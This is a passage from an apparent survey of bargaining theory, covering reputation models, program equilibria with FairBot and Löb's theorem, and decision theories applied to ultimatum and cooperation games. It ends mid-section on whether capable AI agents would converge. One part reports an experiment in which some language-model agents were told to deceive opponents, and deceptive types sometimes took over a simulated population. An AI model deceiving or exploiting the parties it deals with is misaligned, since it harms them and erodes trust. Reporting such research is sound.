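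Over a longer negotiation, a party's demand can also affect how firmly the other is committed. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), a moderate demand makes it easier for the opponent to back down, which weakens her commitment, while an extreme demand leaves her little to gain by giving in. The parties either agree at once or start with incompatible demands and make costly concessions later. The model provides a basis for the Kalai solution, under which the parties' gains over disagreement stand in a fixed ratio. This solution differs from both Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky's, so even a careful model of commitment needn't yield Nash's solution.

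### Pretending to be stubborn

A party that can't commit itself may still gain by pretending that it has. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assumed that each bargainer has a small chance of being stubborn by nature, always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. A rational bargainer can make the same demand as a stubborn one and hope to be mistaken for it. If the two sides' demands are incompatible, a war of attrition follows, in which each waits for the other to give in while delay makes the prize worth less to both.

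Suppose at first that a stubborn Ann or Ben would always demand $7. A rational Ann can take the $3 that Ben's demand leaves her, or hold out for $4 more. If each day of delay costs her 1 percent of the value, waiting another day to take the $3 costs her 3 cents. Waiting is worthwhile only if Ben has at least a 0.75 percent chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, Ben and Ann each have exactly that chance of giving in each day, so both are always indifferent between waiting and giving in.

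As the days pass, each becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. If the initial chance of stubbornness is 1 percent, it reaches 100 percent after about 614 days, and by then any rational party has given in. Half the time, they settle within 46 days. But waiting is never better or worse for a rational Ann than giving in, so she expects no more than $3. The same is true of Ben, so delay destroys at least $4 of the $10 on average. Making stubbornness rarer doesn't reduce the loss, because the daily chance of giving in stays the same.

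The result changes when stubborn bargainers might make many different demands, because a rational bargainer can then choose which of them to imitate. Suppose Ann asks for $6 and Ben for $7. Ben can have $4 immediately and would gain only $3 more by waiting, so to keep him waiting Ann has to be more likely than he is to give in each day. Her daily rate is 1.33 percent and his is 1 percent, so a day of holding out is stronger evidence of stubbornness from her than from him.

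Both must reach certainty at the same time, so Ben has to make up the difference by sometimes giving in at the very start. If each has the same initial chance z of being stubborn, he does so with probability

1 − z^(1/4).

This is 68 percent when z is 1 percent, and 97 percent when z is one in a million. For equally patient bargainers, a demand of $5 has this kind of advantage over any greedier demand. As z approaches zero, rational bargainers therefore ask for about $5 each and agree almost at once. If one is more patient, the shares are inversely proportional to the rates at which delay costs them. If delay costs Ann 1 percent a day and Ben 2 percent, Ann would get $6.67.

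This prediction doesn't depend on the order of offers, as long as both sides can make them frequently. It does require that the possible stubborn demands be closely spaced and that neither side be vastly more likely than the other to be stubborn. With only a few possible demands, delay still disappears except in special cases such as the symmetric one above, but the split depends on which demands are possible. If Ann might be stubborn and Ben almost certainly isn't, she can get nearly the greediest share that a stubborn Ann might demand.

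A laboratory test of the model provides some evidence that people bargain in this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found that subjects imitated the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced. They also found signs of players whose opening demands accommodated stubborn opponents, a type missing from models with only rational and stubborn players.

### Recovering Nash's threats

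Abreu and Gul's bargainers can only wait, but the parties to a strike or a trade dispute can also hurt each other until they settle. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, studied two parties who play the same game repeatedly while they bargain. Their actions determine what each receives until they agree, and at any time they can sign an enforceable contract covering all future rounds.

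If both parties are certain to be rational, any efficient split that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself can be sustained in equilibrium, a result known as a folk theorem. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that each party is stubborn. Stubborn parties may follow complicated plans, such as raising their demands over time or rewarding concessions. Each party announces a plan at the start. A stubborn party announces its real plan, while a rational one can bluff.

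They assume that one of the possible stubborn types on each side follows Nash's 1953 advice. This type demands the share given by his threat formula and carries out the corresponding threat until it gets that share. As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach the split given by Nash's formula. A rational party can secure nearly its Nash share by imitating this simple type, and gains essentially nothing by imitating a more elaborate one. The result holds even if the parties are quite impatient.

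Suppose that Ann and Ben will share $10 a day once they agree, but until then Ann's attack leaves her at −$1 a day and Ben at −$5. Nash's formula gives Ann $7 of the $10. She asks for that, and Ben asks for $4. Each day he holds out, Ben gives up $8, the difference between accepting $3 and staying at −$5. Ann gives up $7, the difference between accepting $6 and staying at −$1. Each would gain the same extra dollar a day if the other gave in, so delay hurts Ben more, and he is the one who must sometimes give in at the start. If Ann couldn't attack and both got nothing while they waited, Ben would give up $3 a day and Ann $6, so she would be the one under pressure.

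These are the strongest results in favor of a predictable split, but their premises differ from those of the argument from commitment. Rational parties here cannot bind themselves to their demands, and each must be slightly unsure whether the other is rational. Without any such doubt, every efficient split is possible again. If each party could bind itself irrevocably before learning what the other had done, they would be playing the kind of game that Ellingsen and Miettinen studied.

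Enforceable contracts are essential too. When Ann offers Ben a contract, he knows exactly what he will get if he accepts. Without contracts, once both parties have shown that they are rational, they face the same wide range of equilibria as before, and uncertainty about stubbornness no longer determines which one they reach.

The announcements are just as important. In Abreu and Pearce's model, a party that claims to be tough is either tough or bluffing. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, removed the announcements and allowed for soft types, who behave exactly like tough ones for a while but may give in later. If Ann imitates a tough type, Ben may think she is probably soft and wait for her to give in. He will eventually be convinced that she is tough, but by then she may have lost more from the delay than she can gain.

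Wolitzky gives an example in which the only possible stubborn type demands half the surplus, and every equilibrium gives two rational players half each. He then makes nine in ten of the stubborn players soft. Now any split that gives each rational player more than 5 percent can be an equilibrium outcome, however rare stubborn players are overall. More generally, he shows that any initial beliefs about the possible types can be modified, without changing the total chance of stubbornness, to allow almost every efficient split. To predict the split, one therefore has to know how common players of Nash's type are compared with those who only look like them, not just that they might exist.

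## Agents that can read each other's programs, 2004–2025

In the argument from commitment, each party can bind itself to a rule that responds to the other party's rule, and both parties can see both rules. Such rules are hard to define because their dependence on each other can be circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that advertise the same product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. If two people instead each promise to do whatever the other does, any matching pair of actions keeps both promises, so the promises don't determine which actions they take.

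Nigel Howard's metagames (1971) avoid this circularity by arranging rules in levels. At the lowest level, a player chooses an action. At each higher level, the player chooses a response to the other player's rules from the level below. The hierarchy never ends, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that its complexity may explain why it has had few applications.

A simpler solution is to make a commitment depend on the wording of the other commitment rather than on the action it leads to. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to two papers from the 1980s, one by the economist Preston McAfee and one by J. V. Howard. Both papers described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned the idea into a general theory in 2004.

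### Matching programs

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who simply choose actions will both defect.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had the players submit programs. A computer lets each program read the other's text, runs both, and carries out the actions they choose. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player can do better by submitting a different one. If both players submit "cooperate if your code equals mine, otherwise defect", both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1.

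This program compares two files, which takes a finite number of steps, and then acts. It doesn't need to predict what the other program will do, so it avoids an endless regress in which each program's prediction depends on the other's. Tennenholtz's programming language also has no loops, so every program written in it stops.

The same trick supports any outcome that the players can produce by acting independently, with or without randomising, and that gives everyone at least their floor. A player's floor is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. All the players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the outcome and how to punish each player. If the texts all match, everyone plays their part, but if one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the floor. Nobody gains by submitting a different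 text, so the outcome is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the ones this method can reach, for any number of players with finite sets of actions.

Kalai and colleagues, two of whom later proposed the coco value, proved a stronger theorem for two players. In their model, a player can choose an action without committing, and the other player's commitment can't depend on which action it was. The players can also randomise together by each submitting a number between 0 and 1 and using the fractional part of the sum as a shared random number. If one player picks at random, the other can't bias the result.

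One of their games shows why shared randomness matters. Two players can each fight or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets $10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get $2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If they toss a fair coin to decide who gives way, each can expect $5. If they randomise separately, the best equal result is an average of $3.125 each, when each fights with probability 5/8. Each player can be sure of at least $2 by fighting, and with shared randomness every division of the $10 that gives both at least $2 on average is an equilibrium outcome. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* deals with players who have private information and can also make its disclosure conditional.

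### Every split of the $10

Suppose Ann and Ben again demand shares of $10, but now each submits a program that makes the demand. Each can hold the other to nothing by demanding the full $10, so both floors are zero. Let x be any number between 0 and 10. Each program checks whether the other player has submitted the matching program. (Neither text has to contain the other, because both players can submit a single text that covers both roles.) If the programs match, Ann's demands $x and Ben's demands the rest, and both get what they demand. If either player submits a different program, the other's program demands the full $10 and the one who switched gets nothing.

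So the two programs are in equilibrium whether x is $5, $7 or $9.99. Nearly every split remains possible, even though Ann and Ben can bind themselves to conditional policies that respond to each other's full text. Unlimited thinking doesn't help much either, because it lets Ann work out what any two programs would do together, but she still has to decide which one to submit.

Letting programs read each other cannot reduce the number of possible splits. If two actions are an equilibrium in the original game, then two programs that always take those actions, regardless of the other's code, are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. Every pair of demands that adds up to $10 was already an equilibrium when Ann and Ben used slips of paper, so all of those pairs remain equilibria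 when they use programs. Conditional programs also add wasteful equilibria, such as one in which Ann and Ben demand $2 each and leave $6 unclaimed.

Threats widen the range further. Suppose Ann can also attack, which would again leave her at −$1 and Ben at −$5. Her floor stays at zero because she doesn't have to attack, but Ben's falls to −$5. Equilibria now run from Ben keeping the whole $10 to Ben giving Ann all of it plus another $5. Nash's formula gives Ann $7, which is within that range, but the parties in his model couldn't bind themselves to demands in advance.

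These results undermine the claim that one particular split will follow, but they still allow for peace, since in each efficient equilibrium the parties divide everything and never carry out their punishments. Peace isn't guaranteed, however. If Ann submits the program for $7 and $3 while Ben submits the one for $4 and $6, the texts don't match, so both programs demand $10 and both players get nothing, even though each program read the other perfectly.

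Kalai and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They compare it to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both happen to sign the same one. They think the two would probably do so if they could talk first. That seems right when the parties care mainly about making some deal, but it is less clear when Ann wants the contract that gives her $7 and Ben wants the one that gives him $6.

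Part of the trouble is that Ann and Ben must choose their programs before seeing each other's, even though the programs can then read each other. If Ann could publish hers first and Ben had to respond to it, she could demand nearly everything, as in Schelling's cross-my-heart world.

Limiting the available commitments might help. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing sets of commitments that allow only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones, and cite Nash's 1953 paper as an early proposal of this kind. But then the designer of the set chooses the split, and the parties are no longer free to bind themselves to whatever policy they like.

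### Cooperating without a copy

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against an equivalent program that contains an extra comment or is written in another language. Barasz and colleagues warn that such programs could form incompatible cliques that defect against each other. Researchers have since found two ways for programs to respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written.

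In one approach, Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. How two FairBots will act against each other is less obvious, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

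Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate itself, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. The same argument does not work for mutual defection, which might seem equally consistent, because the programs act on proofs of cooperation and not on proofs of defection.

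FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and showed that two FairBots still cooperate when k is large enough. They don't need to share any code, but each must cooperate once it finds a proof that the other will, and must allow for longer proofs when the other program is longer. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer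 scientists what two such programs would do, and all of them first answered wrongly. The result helps the argument from commitment because it shows that simple programs can establish that they will both cooperate without unlimited computation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving things about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. It can be easier to run the other program and see what it does. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will ever finish.

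Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each may run the other in turn, but eventually one cooperates without running its opponent. The program that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the first program. If ε is 5 percent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

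An opponent that always defects gets $4 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε dollars. That is no better than the $3 from cooperating when ε is at most two thirds.

Designers who have never met might well choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that programs built by different methods can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot, PrudentBot, the program that sometimes stops, and a variant of FairBot all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to tolerate a program that cooperates at random with probability ε, since such a program will sometimes cooperate even with one that always defects. The program that looks for exact copies of itself cooperates with none of the others.

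Oesterheld's 2018 program works less well with three or more players. If it simulates two opponents and each of them simulates two more, the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by having each program draw a random number of earlier rounds and simulate all the players through those rounds, as if they were playing a repeated game. If the programs share a source of randomness, they can reach any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than their floor.

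Without shared randomness, programs cannot achieve some outcomes. In one example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally. If one or two pirates defect, they get 14 pieces each and those who cooperated get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three times in four. The other two programs each detect this only some of the time, and independently, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The defector can expect at least 10.66 pieces, more than the 10 from an equal share, so equal sharing is not an equilibrium for these programs.

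Ann and Ben don't have this problem when they divide their $10. If Ben demands $3, Ann can't gain by demanding anything other than $7, even if his program never punishes her. Every efficient split therefore remains an equilibrium without shared randomness.

### Why dividing is harder than cooperating

FairBot and similar programs work so well together because the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious outcome to aim for. Each player can guarantee $1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation is the only one of the four possible pairs of actions that gives both players more than that. Designers can therefore all aim for it without ever having spoken to each other.

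Even the prisoner's dilemma contains a bargaining problem if players can commit to randomising, rather than only to cooperating or defecting outright. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates half the time. Ann expects $1.50 and Ben expects $3.50, so both still do better than the $1 they would each get from mutual defection. By Tennenholtz's theorem, this is also an equilibrium outcome, and Ben prefers it to mutual cooperation.

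With the $10, the problem arises immediately, because programs can be written to reach any split. Suppose Ann's program demands $7 if it can prove that Ben's will demand no more than $3, and otherwise demands all $10. Ben's program demands $3 if it can prove that Ann's will demand no more than $7, and otherwise demands all $10. By the same reasoning as for two FairBots, both programs find their proofs, so Ann gets $7 and Ben gets $3.

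Now suppose Ben's program demands $6 if it can prove that Ann's will demand no more than $4, and otherwise demands all $10. Ann's program never demands less than $7, and Ben's never demands less than $6, so neither can find the proof it needs. Both demand $10 and get nothing. These programs can recognise a partner written completely differently, but only if it aims for a compatible split. A program could accept several splits, but it would need a way to choose among them, and Ann and Ben would rank them differently. Programs that can renegotiate may reduce the losses from such clashes.

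More capable programs can make the result less predictable. Cooper and colleagues consider a game in which the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and the second player then returns either $2 or $4. If the second player always returned $2, the first would do better to keep the $3. But returning $2 about half the time gives both players about $3 on average, which the second player prefers to always returning $4. Oesterheld's 2018 program can't sustain an equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second randomises. The newer programs can, so they allow more ways of dividing the $6.

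### Language models as players

All of this theory assumes that programs can understand each other, which most programs couldn't do until recently. Language models can now read and write code well enough for researchers to test it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand strategies from their code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It was still right 84 percent of the time when they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings.

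They then had agents running on another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. There were ten runs of ten stages each. At each stage, the agents saw their opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote new programs, which played ten rounds of a game. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it would help.

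After the first stage, all but about 10 percent of the agents' strategies responded to the opponent's last program. But their programs relied less and less on reading the opponent's code during play, and more on how the opponent had behaved. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types of agent spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers always won. So the ability to read code did not lead to one predictable outcome, even in a game that is easier than bargaining.

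In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's. The model quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, and in two of them the players' combined payoffs reached the maximums of 6 and 22. Both players always received the same payoff in these three games, so they had nothing to bargain over. Performance was unstable in a harder task that involved gathering food on a grid.

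In both experiments, players could see the other program in full. Real agents may know only how another system answers questions, or which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, ranging from exact knowledge of the code to no information. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated evolution.

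*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) came closer to the problem of dividing a sum. In its tournament, a language model applied nine strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one player read the other's strategy and then either shared a sum equally or took it all. Two other models checked the 81 decisions and agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. Strategies that shared only with suitable partners did best. The top one scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

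The top strategy was to share if and only if the other player would share in return. When both players follow this rule, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent with it, as they were for two people who each promise to copy the other. The models chose sharing, although the strategies allowed either outcome.

Glass also simulated a population in which everyone could read everyone else's strategy and successful strategies spread. When selection was strong, the population settled into one of two stable states, depending on the starting mix of strategies. From about 80 percent of random starting points, strategies that punish unconditional sharers for supporting takers became common, and the unconditional sharers disappeared. From the rest, strategies that punish anyone who would exploit an unconditional sharer won, and the unconditional sharers survived.

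Glass's players could only share equally or take everything, so the experiment couldn't show how they would choose between $7 for Ann and $6 for Ben. For six of the nine strategies, he found an alternative that was never worse and sometimes better. Ruling out such strategies narrowed the outcomes a great deal in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, but Glass notes that what can be ruled out depends on which strategies are available. For almost any program Ann might write, Ben could submit one that recognises its exact text and rewards no other, so if she has no idea what he will submit, she can rule out very little.

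## Superrational and functional decision theory applied to bargaining, 1983–2026

Programs can cooperate because each can read the other's code before acting. Researchers have also studied whether agents can cooperate without doing so. If Ann and Ben think in the same way about the same problem, each can infer the other's choice from their own, without signing a contract or publishing any code.

### Choosing alike

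In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) called this way of choosing superrationality. The idea first appeared in his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, which reported an experiment on twenty of his friends. Each friend, deciding alone, made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, but whatever the others did, each would earn more by defecting.

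Hofstadter argued that they should all cooperate anyway. Everyone who understands a valid argument must accept it, just as two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. So if the dilemma can be settled by reasoning, all twenty players will reach the same answer. Only two outcomes are then possible, $57 each or $19 each, and every player prefers $57.

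Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons other than his argument, including one who had tossed a coin and another who didn't want to go on record as a defector. Hofstadter's argument was about ideal reasoners, so the result doesn't refute it, but it shows that bright people who received the same letter didn't all reason alike.

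Besides being rational, each player must also rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, devised a dilemma in which twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody presses a button. Anyone who presses gets $100, and a single press leaves those who held back with nothing. Everyone wants the same outcome, but if the players decide independently, holding back is worthwhile only if each of the other nineteen is at least about 89 percent likely to hold back. A player who wavers slightly and thinks the others are similar has to conclude that they are all wavering, which is a reason to press.

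When Ann and Ben each write down a demand for a share of $10, superrationality implies that both write $5. It assumes that they will write the same number, and any number above $5 gets them nothing, while any number below $5 leaves money unclaimed. The other efficient splits are still equilibria, but Ann and Ben can reach them only by writing different numbers.

Identical reasoners do less well when the best outcomes require them to act differently. In the earlier game, where each of two players can fight or give way, identical reasoners without a shared coin do best by each fighting with probability 5/8. Both then fight 39 percent of the time, even though each knows exactly how the other thinks.

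### Different positions

In Hofstadter's experiment, the same common choice was best for every player. That isn't so when the parties' options differ. In the lopsided bargaining problem from the start, the Nash solution gave Ann and Ben 6 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave Ann 7.14 and Ben 4.29. Even if both are certain that they will apply the same rule, Ann would prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben would prefer Nash, so their certainty doesn't settle which rule to choose.

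*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) proposes how agents should act when they may have copies. It has the same difficulty, because agents who are not identical can disagree about who should get most of the gains from trade, which turns a simple decision into a negotiation. The theory is therefore incomplete without an agreed way of dividing the gains.

Ann and Ben might try to restore the symmetry by choosing a rule before they know which of them will be in which position, but their choice would depend on the arbitrary scale of Ann's payoffs. With an equal chance of each position, Nash's rule gives an average payoff of 6 and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives about 5.71, so they would choose Nash's. Doubling all of Ann's numbers would raise the averages to 9 and about 9.29, which favors Kalai-Smorodinsky. The agreement with the highest average would then be the one that gives Ann everything and Ben nothing,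 with an average of 10.

### The ultimatum game by type of agent

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act can't influence. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act with the best expected outcome, treating the act itself as evidence about the world. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that leads to the best results.

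A prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically illustrates the difference between causal and functional decision theory. The twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A causal reasoner defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and her twin does the same. A functional reasoner treats both choices as outputs of the same function, so she cooperates and so does her twin.

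Functional decision theory is a logical decision theory (LDT). Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) was an earlier version of the idea that an agent chooses the output of a computation. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Updatelessness matters most in bargaining, because it affects how an agent responds to an offer the other side has already made.

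Suppose two players are in an ultimatum game over $10, with offers in whole dollars from $1 to $9, and each understands how the other decides well enough to predict their choices. If both are causal reasoners, the proposer offers $1, knowing that a responder offered $1 can only choose between $1 and nothing, and so will accept. Two evidential reasoners do the same, because once the responder has seen the offer, refusing it is no longer evidence of a better one.

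An LDT proposer also offers a causal responder $1. It first looks for a way to get $10 and finds none. It then looks for a way to get $9 and can prove that offering $1 will achieve this.

A causal proposer who faces an updateless LDT responder has to offer $9 and settle for the remaining $1. The responder chooses a policy for every possible offer, taking into account how the policy affects a proposer who predicts it. It chooses to refuse everything below $9 because the proposer, predicting that lower offers would fail, will then offer $9. The responder would refuse $1 even if the proposer offered it by mistake, because accepting would belong to a different policy that leads proposers to offer $1.

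Unlike a causal responder, the LDT responder can get $9 without committing in advance, but only if the proposer can predict its response.

Suppose that Ann proposes, Ben responds, and both are LDT agents. If Ann takes Ben's policy as given and adapts to it, he can get $9 by refusing anything less. If Ben is the one who adapts, Ann can keep $9 by offering $1 whatever his policy is. Ann would be foolish to give in to a policy that Ben adopted only because he expected her to give in, and Ben can reason in the same way about her $1 offer. Ann's making the first offer doesn't settle who should adapt, because each is responding to a prediction of the other's policy, and neither policy is clearly "logically first". If both hold out, Ann offers $1, Ben refuses, and they get nothing.

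Proponents of LDT have conceded that they have not derived a formal solution to this case from any plausible version of the theory. Yudkowsky has informally proposed that responders refuse unfair offers with some probability.

If Ann and Ben use exactly the same procedure, they can be sure of a deal, but this alone doesn't settle how they split the money. Suppose the procedure has to choose a policy before roles are assigned, and the policy is to offer x dollars as proposer and accept x or more as responder. This yields 10 − x dollars in one role and x in the other, which averages $5 whatever x is. The even split is best only if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

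LDT doesn't make agents generous either. Soares has stressed that they cooperate only where it gets them more of what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, an LDT agent defects, because nothing it does will change what is written on the rock. It would cooperate with the rock only if enough of the other players it might meet would punish it for defecting. Suppose it gets $3 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and $4 for defecting against a cooperator. Even if all the other players would punish it by defecting against it, it would still defect against rocks if they made up more than two thirds of its expected opponents.

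To get a fair deal from an LDT agent, a party has to make its conduct depend on what the agent will do. If Ben hands over his goods merely hoping that Ann will pay later, he would do so whether or not she was going to pay, so she gains nothing by paying.

### Cooperation without contact

Superrational reasoning needs no communication, so it might apply even to parties who can never meet. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explores this possibility for a universe large enough to contain many other civilisations. If humans take into account the values of similar reasoners elsewhere, those reasoners are more likely to take human values into account. The help doesn't have to come from the particular civilisations that humans benefit. Oesterheld argued that to get the full gains from trade, all collaborators should maximise the same impartially weighted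 sum of their utility functions.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treated the choice of compromise as a bargaining problem. In a version of its main example, Ann has 10 units of resources and Ben has 5. They are in places that can't affect each other, but each cares about what happens in both. Each unit spent on Ann's goal adds 1 to her payoff. Spending s units on Ben's goal in one place adds √(2s) to his payoff, so the first units spent in each place help him most. If both pursue only their own goals, Ann gets 10 and Ben gets about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Ann spends 1.85 units on Ben's goal and Ben spends 3.15 on hers, which gives Ann 11.3 and Ben 3.85.

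To avoid waste, Ann and Ben must both give Ben's payoff the same weight relative to Ann's. If Ann spends 1 unit on Ben's goal and Ben spends 3, Ann gets 11 and Ben gets 3.86. If each spends 2 units on it, Ann still gets 11 but Ben gets 4. Treutlein proves this more generally for parties whose payoffs add up across places and whose sets of options have smooth boundaries.

But a common weight can favor either party. If both treat a unit of Ben's payoff as worth w units of Ann's, Ann gets 15 − w² and Ben gets 2w. Any w between about 1.58 and 2.24 leaves both better off than on their own. A weight of 1.6 gives Ann 12.44 and Ben 3.2, while 2.2 gives Ann 10.16 and Ben 4.4. Choosing the weight therefore raises the same bargaining problem as choosing the split.

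A mismatch does much less damage here than when Ann and Ben make incompatible demands for the $10, because each is only deciding how to spend their own resources and no deal can fall through. If Ann uses 1.6 and Ben uses 2.2, they get about 11.3 and 3.8, which is nearly as good as the Nash solution. Treutlein leaves open how much such mismatches would waste in general.

Oesterheld had suggested setting the weights by rescaling every utility function to have the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than having no compromise. In one example, both players would get 0 on their own, but maximizing the rescaled sum gives one player −1 and the other 3, so the first would have no reason to take part.

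Treutlein prefers to choose the agreement directly and suggests the Nash solution as a focal point because it is simple, several sets of axioms and models of negotiation support it, and reasoners elsewhere might discover it early. Literature searches for non-cooperative models turned up more than ten times as many papers for Nash as for Kalai-Smorodinsky, though Treutlein admits that Nash's fame and head start may partly explain this. The searches also cover only human research, which is weak evidence about what would stand out to reasoners on other planets.

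These parties also need an equilibrium concept in which one party's choice can be evidence about another's. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which is a shared belief about what all the parties will do. Any choice a party might make under this belief must be at least as good for it as the alternatives, given what each choice would indicate about the others.

For example, suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma think that both will almost certainly cooperate, with a tiny chance that both will defect. With payoffs of $3 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection, a player who cooperates can expect $3 and one who defects can expect $1, so cooperating is better. The tiny chance is needed to define what a player's defection would indicate about the other player's choice, and the definition lets it shrink to zero. If the players thought their choices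 were independent, only ordinary Nash equilibria would remain.

Treutlein extends a folk theorem of Spohn's to cases with many parties and private information. If an outcome is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the parties believe that if any of them departs from the outcome, the others will play their parts in that Nash equilibrium.

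When Ann and Ben bargain over $10, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to demand all of it, which leaves them with nothing. They could therefore believe that Ben will demand $3 if Ann demands $7 and $10 if she demands anything else, and that Ann will demand $7 if Ben demands $3 and $10 if he demands anything else. Similar beliefs support every other efficient split. The theorem allows the Nash solution but gives no reason to expect it over the other outcomes it allows.

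Outcomes based on threats can also be dependency equilibria. In another of Treutlein's examples, the ordinary Nash equilibrium gives two players 3 each. If Nash's theory of threats determines the disagreement point, one player gets 2.5 and the other 4.75, which is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter to parties who never communicate, but treats the choice of disagreement point as an open problem.

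With more than two parties, some may do better by leaving the rest out. In one example, two players could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution gives them 4.33 each and a third player 5.67, even though the third player can do little for them.

The gains from cooperation also depend on how likely each party thinks others are to have different values. Treutlein considers two types of agent whose payoffs grow with the square root of the resources spent on their goals. If each thinks half of the others are of the opposite type, cooperation raises their expected payoffs by 41 percent. If each thinks only a tenth are, the gain is 0.6 percent. The gain falls more slowly with this share when payoffs grow with the logarithm of resources.

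The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research lists two pieces from 2023 on asymmetric cases, but the center does not currently prioritize the subject.

### Would capable agents reason alike?

Hofstadter assumed that all rational thinkers reach the same answer. The corresponding claim about advanced AI is that sufficiently capable agents will converge on one way of bargaining, know that they have done so, and therefore make matching demands.

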